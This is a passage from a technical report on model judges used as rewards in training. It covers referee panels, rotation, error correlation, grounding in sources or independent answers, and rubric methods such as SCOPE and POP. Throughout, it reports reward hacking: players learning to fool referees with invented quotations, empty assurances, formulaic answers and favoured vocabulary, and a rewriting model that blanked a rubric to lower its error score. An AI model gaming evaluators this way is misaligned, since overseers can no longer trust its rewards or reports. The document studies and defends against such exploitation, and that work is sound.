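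**The referee must be able to check the objection.** It can check "The second paragraph contradicts the fifth" by reading the two paragraphs, but "The essay lacks conviction" gives it nothing to verify, so it can only accept or reject the critic's word. A designer could require every objection to quote the sentence it concerns, and have a program confirm the quotation. That would have stopped the invented quotations that Bob used against the weakened referee.

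**A single flaw must be enough to settle the verdict.** A mathematical answer is wrong if one step leads to the wrong number, but an essay with a weak paragraph can still be good. Irving and colleagues list this as a concern, since a debate follows one line of argument and many judgments depend on weighing several. It is safer to give the critic a narrow question, such as whether the essay misstates the opposing view, and to score overall quality separately.

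**Sound objections must succeed more often than unsound ones.** This is a measurable form of the claim about lies and refutations. Readers sort a sample of objections into sound and unsound, and the designer counts how often each kind makes the referee reject an essay it had accepted. In an invented example, training raises the success rate of sound objections from 45% to 60% and that of unsound ones from 15% to 55%. The critic has become more persuasive, but its success is now almost no evidence of a flaw in the essay. A shorter word limit or a stronger referee might restore the difference.

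**Someone must be able to tell whether the essays are improving.** In a zero-sum game, the reward can stay steady whether or not they are. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest using a more powerful model, kept out of training, as a substitute for ground truth. But one of Liu and colleagues' players learned to mislead such a model, so people would still have to read some of the essays.

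## Using panels, ensembles and rotation

A designer can also use several referees, hoping they have different weaknesses. If three referees each accept 30% of bad essays and their mistakes are independent, all three will accept a bad essay only 2.7% of the time. A player would then need a trick that works on every referee, and such tricks should be rarer.

There are several ways to use more than one referee:

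- **Averaging.** The reward is the mean of the referees' scores, so an essay can still do well by scoring very highly with one of them.
- **Majority vote.** More than half of the referees must approve. In the example, 21.6% of bad essays would pass.
- **Unanimity.** Every referee must approve, so each has a veto. This also costs some good essays. If each referee accepts 90% of them independently, all three accept only 73%.
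- **Rotation.** One referee scores a batch or round, and a different one scores the next.
- **Audit.** A held-out referee also scores the essays, but its scores never become rewards.

### Panels for evaluation and panels for training

Panels first became popular for evaluating finished models. In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) found that a panel of smaller models from different families outperformed a single large judge across six datasets, at less than a seventh of the cost. The panel was also less biased towards models related to the judge. In *JudgePanel*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained one 14-billion-parameter model to imitate a panel's discussion. On four benchmarks, it chose the better answer more often than specialised judges of up to 70 billion parameters.

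Those results concern fixed sets of answers. If one judge overrates bullet points and another overrates long introductions, averaging their scores dilutes both biases. In training, the answers change because the player keeps producing more of whatever the panel overrates. A panel can be less biased than any of its members on a fixed test and still have a weakness that a player can find.

Researchers tested ensembles against this pressure before model judges became common as rewards. In 2023, Coste and colleagues found that ensembles of reward models reduce over-optimisation, and Eisenstein and colleagues found that they do not eliminate it. Afrin and Shihab (2026) summarise this work in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*. They report that ensembles helped more when their members already differed before reward-model training began, but that some failures could still be exploited in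 every member.

### Three referees and the same wrong answers

Zhou tested unanimity, the strictest rule, on the mathematics answers from the main self-play experiment. The panel was the player's own model, Qwen3-4B, plus Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B. If their mistakes were independent, their false-positive rates after training would imply that all three accepted 0.906 × 0.568 × 0.918, or 47%, of the wrong answers. All three actually accepted 55%, or 581 wrong answers instead of about 497. This was the mildest result from three seeds, and the average was 65%.

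Llama alone accepted 57%, so adding the other two referees made almost no difference. The panel also rejected about 36% of the right answers. About 23% of the answers it approved were right, compared with 20% of all answers.

The same comparison is possible for the answers from before self-play, and for programs that a different panel of three judged without any training:

| Wrong answers | Expected unanimous acceptance if independent | Actual |
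|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, before self-play | 24% | 44% |
| Mathematics, after self-play | 47% | 55% |
| Programming, no training | 7% | 16% |

The gap between the two columns comes from mistakes that the referees share, but after self-play the rise in the first column is the bigger problem. Self-play raised all three false-positive rates, so the panel would have accepted nearly half of the wrong answers even if the referees' mistakes had been independent. The change was often abrupt. In 255 cases, all three referees accepted the answer given after training when they had not all accepted the earlier one, and in 117 of those cases none of them had accepted the earlier one.

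### Why counting approvals does not help

Zhou attributes this to shared plausibility, since all three referees judge without a reference answer and respond to how right an answer looks. Suppose half of the wrong answers look plausible, and each referee accepts 90% of those and 10% of the rest, deciding independently within each half. Each referee then accepts 50% of wrong answers overall. If their decisions were independent across all wrong answers, all three would accept 12.5% of them, but here all three accept 36.5%, almost all from the plausible half.

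A different voting rule can't solve the problem. Zhou proves this for every rule with two properties: an extra approval never turns acceptance into rejection, and an answer that everyone approves passes. Averaging, majority vote and unanimity all qualify. In plain words, the proof runs as follows:

1. For each answer, give each referee a randomly drawn threshold. The referee approves if the answer's plausibility is above it.
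2. Keep the thresholds fixed and make the answer more plausible. Some referees may switch from rejection to approval, but none will switch back.
3. The panel's decision can therefore change only from rejection to acceptance.
4. This is true for every set of thresholds, so the panel's overall chance of accepting a wrong answer never falls as the answer becomes more plausible.
5. Once each referee approves 99% of the time, all three approve together about 97% of the time, and every rule accepts those answers.

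A stricter rule only raises how plausible a player's answer must be. The proof would not apply to a rule that counted unanimous approval against an answer, but such a rule would reject many of the best answers.

The proof assumes that every referee's approval rises with the same kind of plausibility. A panel can do better if one member checks something else and has a veto. Three models that each judge whether an essay is persuasive probably share most of their weaknesses, so the quotation-checking program suggested for critics' objections would be a more useful third member than a third model.

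### Training against the panel

A player might still find it harder to learn to fool three referees than one. Zhou tested this by rewarding the player only for answers that all three accepted. On a subset of 128 questions, the panel's false-positive rate rose from 41% to 73%, and its J fell from 0.357 to 0.061. Accuracy did not change.

The player also became better at fooling a referee outside the panel. Qwen3-14B, which took no part in the reward, accepted 56% of the wrong answers before training and 85% afterwards. After training on the player's own verdicts alone, it accepted 77%, though this was measured on the full test set. A likely reason is that a trick that works on only one referee earns no reward under unanimity, so the player learns tricks that work on all three, and those also tend to work on a fourth. Qwen3-14B came from the same family as one of the three, so a less closely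 related model might have accepted fewer of the wrong answers.

Rentschler and Roberts (2026) tried averaging in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*. Their player, Qwen3-4B-Base, solved school mathematics problems, and its reward depended on the probability that a referee would answer "Yes" to the question "Is the answer correct?" When the player was its own referee, its accuracy first rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost as high as when it was trained with an answer key. In much longer runs, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising, and the solutions filled up with empty assurances that their conclusion was the only logical one.

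Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the verdicts of four models: the player and frozen Llama, SmolLM3 and Mistral models. The reward became noticeably smoother, but the same late collapse followed. The player again found formulaic solutions that most of the referees endorsed.

This average was stricter than an ordinary one because it used the logarithms of the probabilities. If three referees put the chance of "Yes" at 0.9 and the fourth puts it at 0.01, the ordinary average is 0.68, but averaging the logarithms is equivalent to a probability of 0.29. One firm objection therefore lowered the player's score sharply, yet the player still learned to avoid objections. The smoother curve is also a hazard, because it makes a run look healthier without making it safer.

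A panel may be more useful for auditing. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one model grades answers for training, while GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 grade the same answers only for evaluation. A criterion counts as met only if all three agree that it is. Each of the three agreed with human graders about as often as human graders agree with one another, which is a good reason to choose them, but this agreement could weaken as the player changes. The player fooled Zhou's 14-billion-parameter model even though that model was also held out.

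### What averaging removes and what it leaves

Afrin and Shihab analyse averaging mathematically. They treat each referee's score as the text's true quality plus an error, and split the error into a part that all referees share and a part specific to each. If every referee's error has variance σ² and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, the error of the mean of J referees has variance:

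v = σ² × (1/J + ρ × (J − 1)/J)

With σ² = 1 and ρ = 0.5, v is 1 for one referee, 0.625 for four and 0.563 for eight. It never falls below 0.5, because averaging cancels only the part of the error that referees don't share.

Disagreement among referees reveals only the errors that differ between them, which averaging already reduces. If every referee adds a point for a confident opening, they will agree, and their scores will look the same as if confident openings were worth a point. Afrin and Shihab prove that no calculation from the referees' scores alone can distinguish these two cases. A designer who sends only disputed essays to human readers will therefore miss essays that the whole panel overrates.

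They also calculate how much a limited search can exploit the panel's errors. If a player writes K texts and the panel picks the one it scores highest, it overrates that text on average by at most √(2v × log K), apart from any error that affects all K texts equally. The chosen text is worse than the best of the K by at most twice that amount on average. Both limits assume that extreme errors are no more common than under a normal distribution.

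With 16 texts, the first limit is 2.35 for a single referee and 1.86 for the panel of four. The panel's limit reaches 2.35 at about 84 texts, so the panel allows about five times as many attempts for the same limit. That is useful for best-of-N selection but less reassuring for training, where a player makes many thousands of attempts. The result also doesn't fully cover training, because it requires the errors to stay as well behaved as they were before the player started adapting to the scores.

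A test of selection found about as much benefit as one would expect from this. Five referees chose among 32 answers that a very weak model had written to each of 120 school mathematics problems. Averaging all five referees' scores raised the share of correct choices by 2.8 percentage points over single referees and reduced the overrating of the chosen answers. But the panel still picked a correct answer for only 10% of the problems, when a perfect referee would have found one for about 37%. Taking the lowest score, penalising disagreement and weighting the referees by their correlations did not clearly improve on the plain average.

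### Rotating referees and criteria

Rotation changes which referee scores the player from batch to batch, and it takes less compute than a full panel because only one referee scores each batch. It protects less than it first appears to, because over a long run it rewards a trick as much as averaging does. Suppose a trick adds 4 points with one referee out of four and nothing with the others. Averaging adds 1 point every time, while rotation adds 4 points a quarter of the time, so the long-run total is the same. If a trick works on all four referees, both methods reward it in every batch. Unlike a unanimity rule, rotation does not let one referee block a reward that the others would give.

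The closest test comes from Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2024), in *LASeR*. They trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on preferences from four reward models and measured accuracy on three reasoning benchmarks:

| How the reward models were used | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| The one with the best benchmark score, throughout | 74.87% |
| Scores averaged | 73.65% |
| One chosen at random for each batch | 74.74% |
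| One at a time in a fixed order | 74.95% |
| One chosen by LASeR for each batch | 76.32% |

Simple rotation beat averaging by a little over a point and did about as well as the best single reward model. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that averaging did worse because the reward models often contradicted one another. They measured how much the player learned but not how much it learned to exploit its referees, so a rise in accuracy doesn't show whether rotation resists exploitation.

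LASeR learns which reward model suits each kind of prompt. It favours the reward model whose preferences give the player the lowest training loss, meaning the preferences the player learns to follow most clearly. This worked well in its experiments, but over a long training run it could also favour the one whose weaknesses are easiest to learn.

Changing the criteria is better supported by evidence than changing the referee. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) removed a random 30% or 50% of each rubric's criteria from the reward at every training step. GPT-4o-mini graded all training answers to the same prompt on the same remaining criteria, so GRPO could still compare them. The stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 regularly graded answers to separate test questions, and its grades did not affect the reward.

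With the full rubric, Claude's score for an 8-billion-parameter player's answers to medical questions peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score for the same answers climbed to 72%. Dropping half the criteria raised Claude's average score over steps 400 to 600 from 28.2% to 30.1% on medical questions and from 50.4% to 57.4% on science questions, but hardly changed the peaks. On science, the score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 with the full rubric. Dropping half the criteria slowed exploitation but didn't stop it, and dropping 60% did slightly worse than dropping none.

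Criteria in a rubric can be correlated, just as referees can. If three criteria all ask for clear organisation and each has an independent 50% chance of removal, all three disappear together only 12.5% of the time, so the player can still earn points for tidy headings the other 87.5%. When Yang and colleagues removed similar criteria as a group, the scores Claude gave improved further on both subjects and at every model size. They ran each setting only once, and the evidence depends on Claude's judgment, but the method adds no referee calls and would be easy to try on an essay rubric.

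A third option is to rotate the referee's instructions. *AgentTune* (2026), a toolkit for training AI agents, picks a judge prompt at random for each call so that a player can't adapt to a single wording. Within a GRPO group, though, the same version of the referee should judge every essay with the same prompt. Liu and colleagues, whose players learned to mislead even a stronger judge, recommend research on combining several judges and prompts. So far, researchers have proposed rotating referees or their prompts more often than they have tested whether it protects against exploitation.

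### Measuring whether a panel's mistakes are independent

Since agreement among referees can't reveal a shared mistake, measuring independence requires trusted labels. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, uses a method that works for any panel. For each referee, record a 1 for every wrong verdict and a 0 for every right one. Calculate the correlation between each pair of records, and call the average φ. A panel of k referees is then worth:

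effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Suppose that two referees each misjudge 60 of 200 essays, and that 36 of these are the same essays. If their errors were independent, they would share about 18. The correlation between their errors is 0.43, and a panel of three referees with that average correlation would be equivalent to about 1.6 independent votes.

Kohli had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, using items with 100 human labels each. The models' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. Independent models with the same error rates would have reached about 94% together. Hossain and colleagues found similar losses in panels that chose between two answers. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports them for a panel that checked product labels for online shops, and *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li,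 Yu and Li, 2026) reports them for a much larger panel on sentence tasks like Kohli's.

| Panel | Referees | Average correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues, five open-weight models with two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues, GPT, Claude and Grok models | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Li, Yu and Li | 32 | not reported | 2.0–2.2 |

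Adding more referees of the same kind helps little. At a correlation of 0.39, even an unlimited number would count as only about 2.6 independent votes (1/0.39). Choosing referees from different model families sometimes helps. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation was 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them, but the strongest models that Hossain and colleagues tested were about as correlated across companies as within one.

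Mixing strong and weaker models increased independence more, but it didn't improve accuracy. Adding five open-weight models to six leading ones raised the panel's worth from 1.9 to 3.8 independent votes. The mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the GPT, Claude and Grok models alone. Replacing redundant members is a cheaper approach. Li, Yu and Li replaced at most two members in panels of five or seven, which made the panels 25–56% more diverse on a related measure and slightly more accurate.

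Some correlation between models' errors arises because certain items are hard for everyone. Kohli checked for this by shuffling each model's errors among items of similar difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed about them. The average correlation was 0.39 before shuffling and 0.06 after, so difficulty explained little of it.

Mistakes in the labels also distort the measurement. If a reader wrongly marks a good essay as bad, every referee that accepted it will appear to have made the same mistake. Afrin and Shihab show how to remove this effect from numerical scores with two sources of labels that have independent errors. For essays, that means comparing one referee's scores with one reader's and the other referee's scores with a second reader's, and measuring how much the two sets of errors vary together.

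For training, the most useful version of the test uses only bad essays. It compares the share that all the referees accept with the product of their false-positive rates, which is the share predicted if their errors were independent (as in the table of Zhou's results). Researchers should repeat the test on new essays as training continues and record the panel's J each time. In Zhou's mathematics experiment, unanimous acceptance was 1.8 times the independent prediction before self-play and 1.2 times afterwards. By that measure the panel had become more independent, but its J had fallen from 0.31 to 0.09.

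## Tying verdicts to independent answers, references and source documents

A panel fails when all its members judge an answer by how plausible it looks. Grounding gives a referee something to check the answer against, such as its own solution, a document that the player doesn't have, a reference answer or the output of a program. Each option needs more outside information than the one before, and none of them covers everything that makes a text good.

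### Committing to an answer first

The simplest method has the referee produce its own answer and needs no outside information. When Zhou told a mathematics referee to recompute each answer, it still accepted 72% of the trained player's wrong ones. Zhou then left the player's answer in view but made the referee write down its own answer before comparing the two, and accept only if they matched. The false-positive rate fell to 1.2%, or roughly one mistaken acceptance among the player's approximately 90 wrong answers to 128 questions.

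In a larger test, the referee solved 1,319 problems without seeing the player's answers. It then accepted 97% of the right answers and about 1% of the wrong ones, both before and after self-play, for a J of 0.96. The same model had a J of 0.06 when it graded the trained player's answers in the ordinary way.

A simple argument explains why this works. Suppose that the player's answer is wrong and the referee has worked out its own answer independently. The two can match only if the referee is wrong too, so:

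false-positive rate ≤ 1 − s

Here, s is the referee's accuracy on the questions the player got wrong. Zhou's referee solved 93% of the problems, so the ceiling is about 0.07. The actual rate was lower because two models that are both wrong often give different answers. If they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, as Kim and colleagues found on multiple-choice questions, the rate would be about 0.04.

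Matching also makes the referee reject right answers when it fails to solve the problem itself. If r is its accuracy on the questions that the player got right, J is at least r + s − 1. With r and s both at 0.93, J is at least 0.86. With both at 0.5, the lower bound is 0, which is not a useful guarantee. A designer should measure s on questions that the player got wrong, because they may be harder than average.

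The ceiling is also a test of independence. A referee that can solve 93% of the problems but accepts 72% of wrong answers can't be relying on its own solutions. Zhou uses the excess of 0.649 over the ceiling to calculate that at least 2 × 0.649² = 0.84 nats (about 1.2 bits) of information per question passes from the player's answer to the referee's. This assumes that the referee at least tried to solve each problem and compare answers, as instructed.

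For training, Zhou used only the version that hides the player's answer. Over two rounds with three seeds, the referee accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. Under ordinary grading, the false-positive rate on the same questions had risen from 0.65 to 0.89. With Gemma-3-12B as the player and Qwen3-4B solving the problems without seeing the player's answers, the rate stayed near 0.005. The method prevented exploitation, but accuracy barely changed in either case.

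Hiding the player's answer from the referee is safer for training, because a player whose answer is visible might learn to write working that leads the referee into the same mistake. Hiding it can also take less compute, since the referee can solve the problem once and check every answer in a GRPO group against that solution.

The method needs a referee that can do the task, which is why it backfired with the 1.7-billion-parameter referee in the programming experiment. With referees of 8 and 14 billion parameters, there was still a gap of about 0.23 between the acceptance rate and the share of chosen programs that passed the tests. Two correct programs can look quite different, so the referee still has to judge whether they are equivalent.

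Essays have no final answer to match. Even in mathematics, the method checks only the result, so a correct answer with nonsensical working would pass. Zhou suggests having the referee commit to a rubric instead, but leaves this for future work. An essay referee could write its criteria before reading any essays, which would at least prevent a persuasive essay from influencing them.

### Giving the referee the source

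A referee can also have information that the player lacks. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) tested whether this helps by changing only what a model judge could see. In one example, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The assistant had retrieved three passages and replied that they didn't contain the answer. A judge that saw only this cautious reply found nothing wrong in three attempts. When it could also see the passages, the judge noticed that one gave a price range per square foot.

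On a set of factual claims with known labels, three judges had a balanced accuracy of 0.565 to 0.587 without the source document and 0.775 to 0.795 with it. Balanced accuracy is (1 + J)/2, so J rose from 0.13–0.17 to 0.55–0.59. The worst judge with the source did much better than the best judge without it, even though the most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest.

Given only the most relevant 11% of the source, the judge found 98% of the errors that it found with the full text. Placing the source among ten irrelevant documents lowered recall, the share of errors found, by 2 to 5 percentage points. These results favour giving an essay referee a short set of relevant passages rather than a large archive. Requiring the judge to cite a numbered source sentence for each complaint reduced false alarms by about 14%.

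A reference answer is a less reliable substitute. It helped on questions with a single answer but not on news summaries. Given only a correct reference summary, the judge did no better than with no source material. Giving the judge the reference along with the original article removed 82% of the precision that the article had provided. Two good summaries can select different facts, and the judge may treat a difference from the reference as a mistake. A referee that compared every persuasive essay with one reference essay could do the same.

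Kumar and colleagues also had a model revise its work using the judge's feedback. When the judge couldn't see the instructions, the share of constraints that the work met fell from 84% to 70%. Telling the model to revise without any feedback raised the share to 87%. No weights changed, but the result suggests that a referee missing essential information can be worse than no referee.

### SCOPE: rubrics from a source document

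*SCOPE* builds this difference in information into self-play. One starting model supplies a Challenger, a Solver and a frozen referee, and each round works as follows:

1. The training code picks a Wikipedia article and a type of task: long-form question answering, summarising, planning or writing. The Challenger reads the article, searches for related material and writes a task.
2. The referee rejects the task if it is unclear which people, places or works it refers to, or if the task is unrelated to the article.
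3. The referee writes three to five short criteria from the task and the source material, before it sees any answers.
4. The Solver answers the task eight times, using a search tool. The referee marks each criterion as met or not, and an answer's score is the share of criteria it meets.
5. GRPO trains the Challenger. Its difficulty reward is highest when the Solver's average score is 0.5, and falls to zero when the average is 0 or 1.
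6. The updated Challenger writes new tasks. The code keeps those with average scores between 0.2 and 0.8, and GRPO trains the Solver on them.

The Solver never receives the article, but its Wikipedia searches may return parts of it. The Challenger and the Solver each train for 20 steps per round, and the main experiments ran for three rounds.

The Solver's reward is:

reward = L × share of criteria met + 0.5 × format score + 0.1 × search score

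L is a length penalty that equals 1 for answers of up to 1,024 tokens, then falls smoothly to 0.05 at 2,048. At 1,536 tokens it is 0.525, so an answer of that length that meets 80% of the criteria scores 0.42 for content, less than the 0.60 for a 1,000-token answer that meets 60%.

After three rounds, the average over eight open-ended benchmarks had risen by 5.4 to 10.4 points. The table compares this with training on about 9,000 curated prompts, with the same starting model as referee:

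| Player | Average: before | Curated prompts | SCOPE | Creative writing: before | Curated prompts | SCOPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.4 | 33.4 | 34.8 | 8.5 | 11.9 | 13.9 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 30.7 | 39.0 | 38.5 | 14.8 | 12.8 | 18.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.7 | 41.5 | 43.1 | 24.9 | 21.0 | 28.4 |

Another model, gpt-5.4-mini, scored all these answers. Short factual questions provide stronger evidence because they have reference answers. Average scores on seven sets of these questions rose by 7.8 to 13.8 points, although a model still judged whether each answer was correct. The Solver had to learn to use the search tool in the first round, which probably accounts for some of the improvement. Qwen3-8B's open-ended average rose by 3.4 points between the end of that round and the end of the third.

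The creative-writing gains are harder to interpret because a story has few facts to check. They also depended on the writing tasks, which covered essays, articles and reports but not fiction. Without those tasks, Qwen3-8B's creative-writing score fell from 24.9 to 20.3.

### Why the source was not enough

Removing parts of the reward showed how players could still exploit a grounded referee. These are Qwen3-8B's averages after three rounds:

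| Version | Open-ended average |
|---|---|
| Full method | 43.1 |
| Challenger frozen after round 1 | 40.5 |
| Untrained model | 37.7 |
| No checks on tasks | 37.4 |
| No length penalty | 32.8 |

Without the checks in step 2, the Challenger learned to write generic tasks that ignored the article but still earned moderate scores. The rubrics then had little to do with the source, so grounding the referee helped little. Without the length penalty, the Solver shortened its private reasoning to make room for a longer visible answer, and training eventually collapsed. Both versions had stayed close to the full method for the first two rounds, so a trial of 40 Solver steps would not have revealed either problem.

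The referee can also miss invented details, because its grading prompt contains the task, the answer and one criterion, but not the article, and its instructions for writing rubrics call only for positive criteria. For a task to summarise a businessman's plan for an arena and a basketball team, the 8-billion-parameter referee's criteria covered the $150 million project, the 2001 proposal and the $125,000 purchase of the team. An answer could include all of these, add an invented opening date and still get full marks.

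In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026) reduce this problem by giving the frozen referee the source passage as well as the rubric. They created about 100,000 questions from scientific and technical documents and trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer them without the passages. The trained model earned 71.7% of the available marks on held-out questions and also improved on four mathematics and science benchmarks that have answer keys. The referee can catch a claim that contradicts the passage, but it can still miss a false claim about something the passage doesn't mention.

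### POP: rubrics from pre-training text

POP, the method from *Bootstrapping Post-training Signals for Open-ended Tasks*, takes its sources from the kind of text used to pre-train language models. It uses medical articles for health questions, book descriptions for creative writing and web pages for general instructions. One model plays every role:

1. It reads a text and writes a question and a reference answer.
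2. It answers the question up to 32 times without the text.
3. It reads the text, the reference answer and a sample of the other answers, then writes up to five criteria. Where possible, it copies the correct fact from the text into the criterion.
4. It gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 on every criterion and calculates a weighted average.
5. DPO trains it to prefer the highest-scoring answer to the lowest-scoring one.

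The code discards pairs whose lengths differ by more than 100 words, which reduces the incentive to write longer answers. Unlike *SCOPE*, which commits to its criteria in advance, POP chooses them after seeing the answers. This helps the model find criteria that separate the answers, but a feature that many answers share could also influence the criteria.

With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, scores rose from 40.4 to 41.1 on health questions, from 59.8 to 62.6 on creative writing and from 70.3 to 72.3 on IFEval, whose instructions a program can check. These gains were smaller than SCOPE's, but the two aren't directly comparable because the SCOPE experiments used a different judge and let the model search. In those experiments, the same model scored 16.1 on health questions before training.

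The source text seems to have made only a modest difference. The base version's health score was about 29% when the model wrote its rubrics without the text and 29.6% when it wrote them with the text, a difference within the margin of error. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the direction of 85% of the training pairs when the rubrics used the text and 82% when they didn't. Most of the signal may therefore come from choosing the highest- and lowest-scoring of many answers. The model also graded more generously than GPT-4o-mini did with the same rubrics, averaging 1.23 out of 2 compared with 0.95.

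For creative writing, a book description can suggest a theme or setting but can't show whether a new story is good, so assessments of originality and craft still depend on the referee's judgment. In the detailed results, neither the base nor the instruction-tuned model consistently improved on the criteria for unoriginal or amateurish writing.

### What a good rubric needs

*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) recommends basing a rubric's criteria on expert guidance, covering several aspects of quality, giving important criteria more weight and making sure each can be judged on its own. It also recommends negative criteria for common errors, which would help with the invented opening date.

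One advantage of a rubric is that it can give partial credit, which makes tied scores within a GRPO group less likely. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), sparse rewards left only about 6.5% of groups with a useful training signal. Adding an expert-based rubric to a denser reward improved the results. Two judges from other model families, which saw a reference answer but not the rubric, also scored the resulting answers higher.

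Grading on several criteria can also average out random mistakes. Bhattarai and colleagues measure this with an effective number of criteria, 1/Σα², where α is each criterion's share of the total weight. Five equally weighted criteria count as five, and independent noise in the total has a fifth of the variance it would have with one criterion. If one criterion has 80% of the weight and four others have 5% each, they count as only about 1.5. Averaging doesn't help with mistakes that affect all the criteria, such as a preference for confident writing.

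A poor rubric can make a judge less accurate than it would be with no rubric. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that automatically written rubrics lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on one set of comparisons from 55.6% to 42.9%. On another set of 1,147 difficult pairs, replacing model-written rubrics with human ones raised judges' accuracy by an average of 27%. The models' rubrics tended to favour format and length over the task's unstated requirements.

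Even careful criteria can miss overall quality. The survey by Chen and colleagues reports that, on expert legal work, rubric scores had a rank correlation of 0.15 with true quality, compared with 0.91 for direct comparisons between documents. Persuasive essays may have the same problem, because an essay can meet every criterion without convincing anyone. However, direct comparison isn't a safe replacement in training. Kenton and colleagues' player took less time to exploit a referee that compared answers than one that judged each answer separately.

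### Adding checks that don't depend on opinion

A program can check some of the criteria in place of a language model. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) labels each criterion as checkable or fuzzy. A deterministic program handles the checkable ones, such as whether an answer gives a particular time, and a language model judges only the fuzzy ones. For an essay about closing a city centre to cars, a program could check the length, confirm that each quotation appears in the source and look up every cited figure, but it couldn't check whether a genuine figure supports the argument.

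A small specialised model can also check answers against a source. Kumar and colleagues split answers into claims and compared each one with the source using an entailment model, which checks only whether one text follows from another. It found 92.7% of the errors, about as many as a full language-model judge, and raised a quarter fewer false alarms. It did little better than chance on summaries, where the wording differs more from the source, so it suits literal claims better than loose paraphrase.

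Another option is to combine a verified reward with the referee's opinion. *AudioRSI* (2026), a method for training models to reason about sound, adds a self-critique score to the reward for the correct answer:

total reward = outcome reward + α × average result against the other responses

A win counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. This verdict is multiplied by α and added to the outcome reward. If the outcome reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is 0.2, a wrong answer gets at most 0.2 and a right one at least 1. The referee can influence which right answer scores highest, but can't make a wrong answer beat a right one. An essay has no comparable right-or-wrong outcome, though a failed fact check could cap its reward in a similar way.

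Training can also mix tasks that have answer keys with tasks that don't. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment in which a mixture of verifiable and rubric rewards did better than either alone. The verifiable tasks may help preserve the player's reasoning, but they don't correct the referee's verdicts on essays.

### Calibrating a critic on tasks with answers

A more ambitious idea is to correct the referee itself on tasks with known answers, then use it where there are none. The training code asks it to judge answers whose correctness is known and rewards correct verdicts. Recent systems use several versions of this:

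- Self-Principled Critique Tuning, as described in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), has a model write principles and critiques for each task, then uses rule-based rewards to improve its judgments.
- RLCER, according to Chen and colleagues, keeps only the criteria whose scores correlate with correct answers.
- RubricForge, from *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026), fits rubrics to outcomes that a program has checked. It then freezes them for measuring AI agents and doesn't use them as a reward.
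- *Reward Engine* (2026) tests a reward on counterexamples before using it. Each repair must also pass the earlier tests, and the reward stays frozen while in use.

The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* describes Kimi K2, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, as using explicit criteria for success and tool use in both data generation and training. Such criteria make a reward easier to inspect, but they don't show that practice on checkable tasks makes a critic better at judging open-ended ones.

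Calibration on mathematics probably will not carry over fully to essays. A critic trained on arithmetic might learn to solve the problems rather than evaluate arguments. A criterion such as "shows clear steps" might correlate with correct answers in mathematics but reward neat, false reasoning in an essay. Even within mathematics, the correlation could disappear once players learn to present wrong answers in clear steps.

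SpyRL provides the closest evidence, since its voters trained on a question with a known answer. It is weak evidence that they learned to judge writing, because the spy's missing information could explain both their votes and the low rankings of the stories they voted against.

A designer can test transfer by measuring J on reader-rated essays before and after calibration. Suppose calibration raises a critic's J from 0.40 to 0.80 on mathematics, but only from 0.35 to 0.37 on 100 good and 100 bad essays. Each essay figure has a standard error of about 0.07, so the test provides no evidence of improvement there. The critic may still be useful for checking calculations in essays, but its judgments of persuasiveness would need to be grounded in something else.

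## Detecting referee drift and testing whether gains are real

Grounding makes a referee harder to fool, but it doesn't show whether a particular training run has worked. Suppose the share of essays that the referee accepts rises from 50% to 70%. The rise can have three causes, alone or together:

- **Better players.** The essays have improved by the standard that the referee is meant to apply.
- **A changed referee.** Its weights, prompt or surrounding code are different, and it now gives the same essay a higher score.
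- **An unchanged referee that fails on new kinds of output.** The players have started to write in ways that it overrates.

Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, reports false gains both from a changed referee and from an unchanged one, based on months of running systems in which one model rewrites prompts and another scores the results. In the first case, the rewriting model replaced a referee's entire rubric with a placeholder. The referee stopped returning scores, so the code recorded 3 out of 5 every time. These default scores happened to be closer to the reference scores than the referee's real judgments had been, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the system chose the empty rubric as the best one. In the second case, the rewriting model filled an agent's explanations with vocabulary that the unchanged referee favoured. The share of explanations the referee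 accepted rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, although the agent was no better at finding defects.

### Why a 50% win rate is uninformative

Two evenly matched copies of a model each win about half their games, whether both have Elo ratings of 1,000 or 2,000, so a steady 50% win rate is no sign of progress. In a game with unequal roles, such as a player and a critic, one role may win a steady 70% of the time instead, but that doesn't show progress either.

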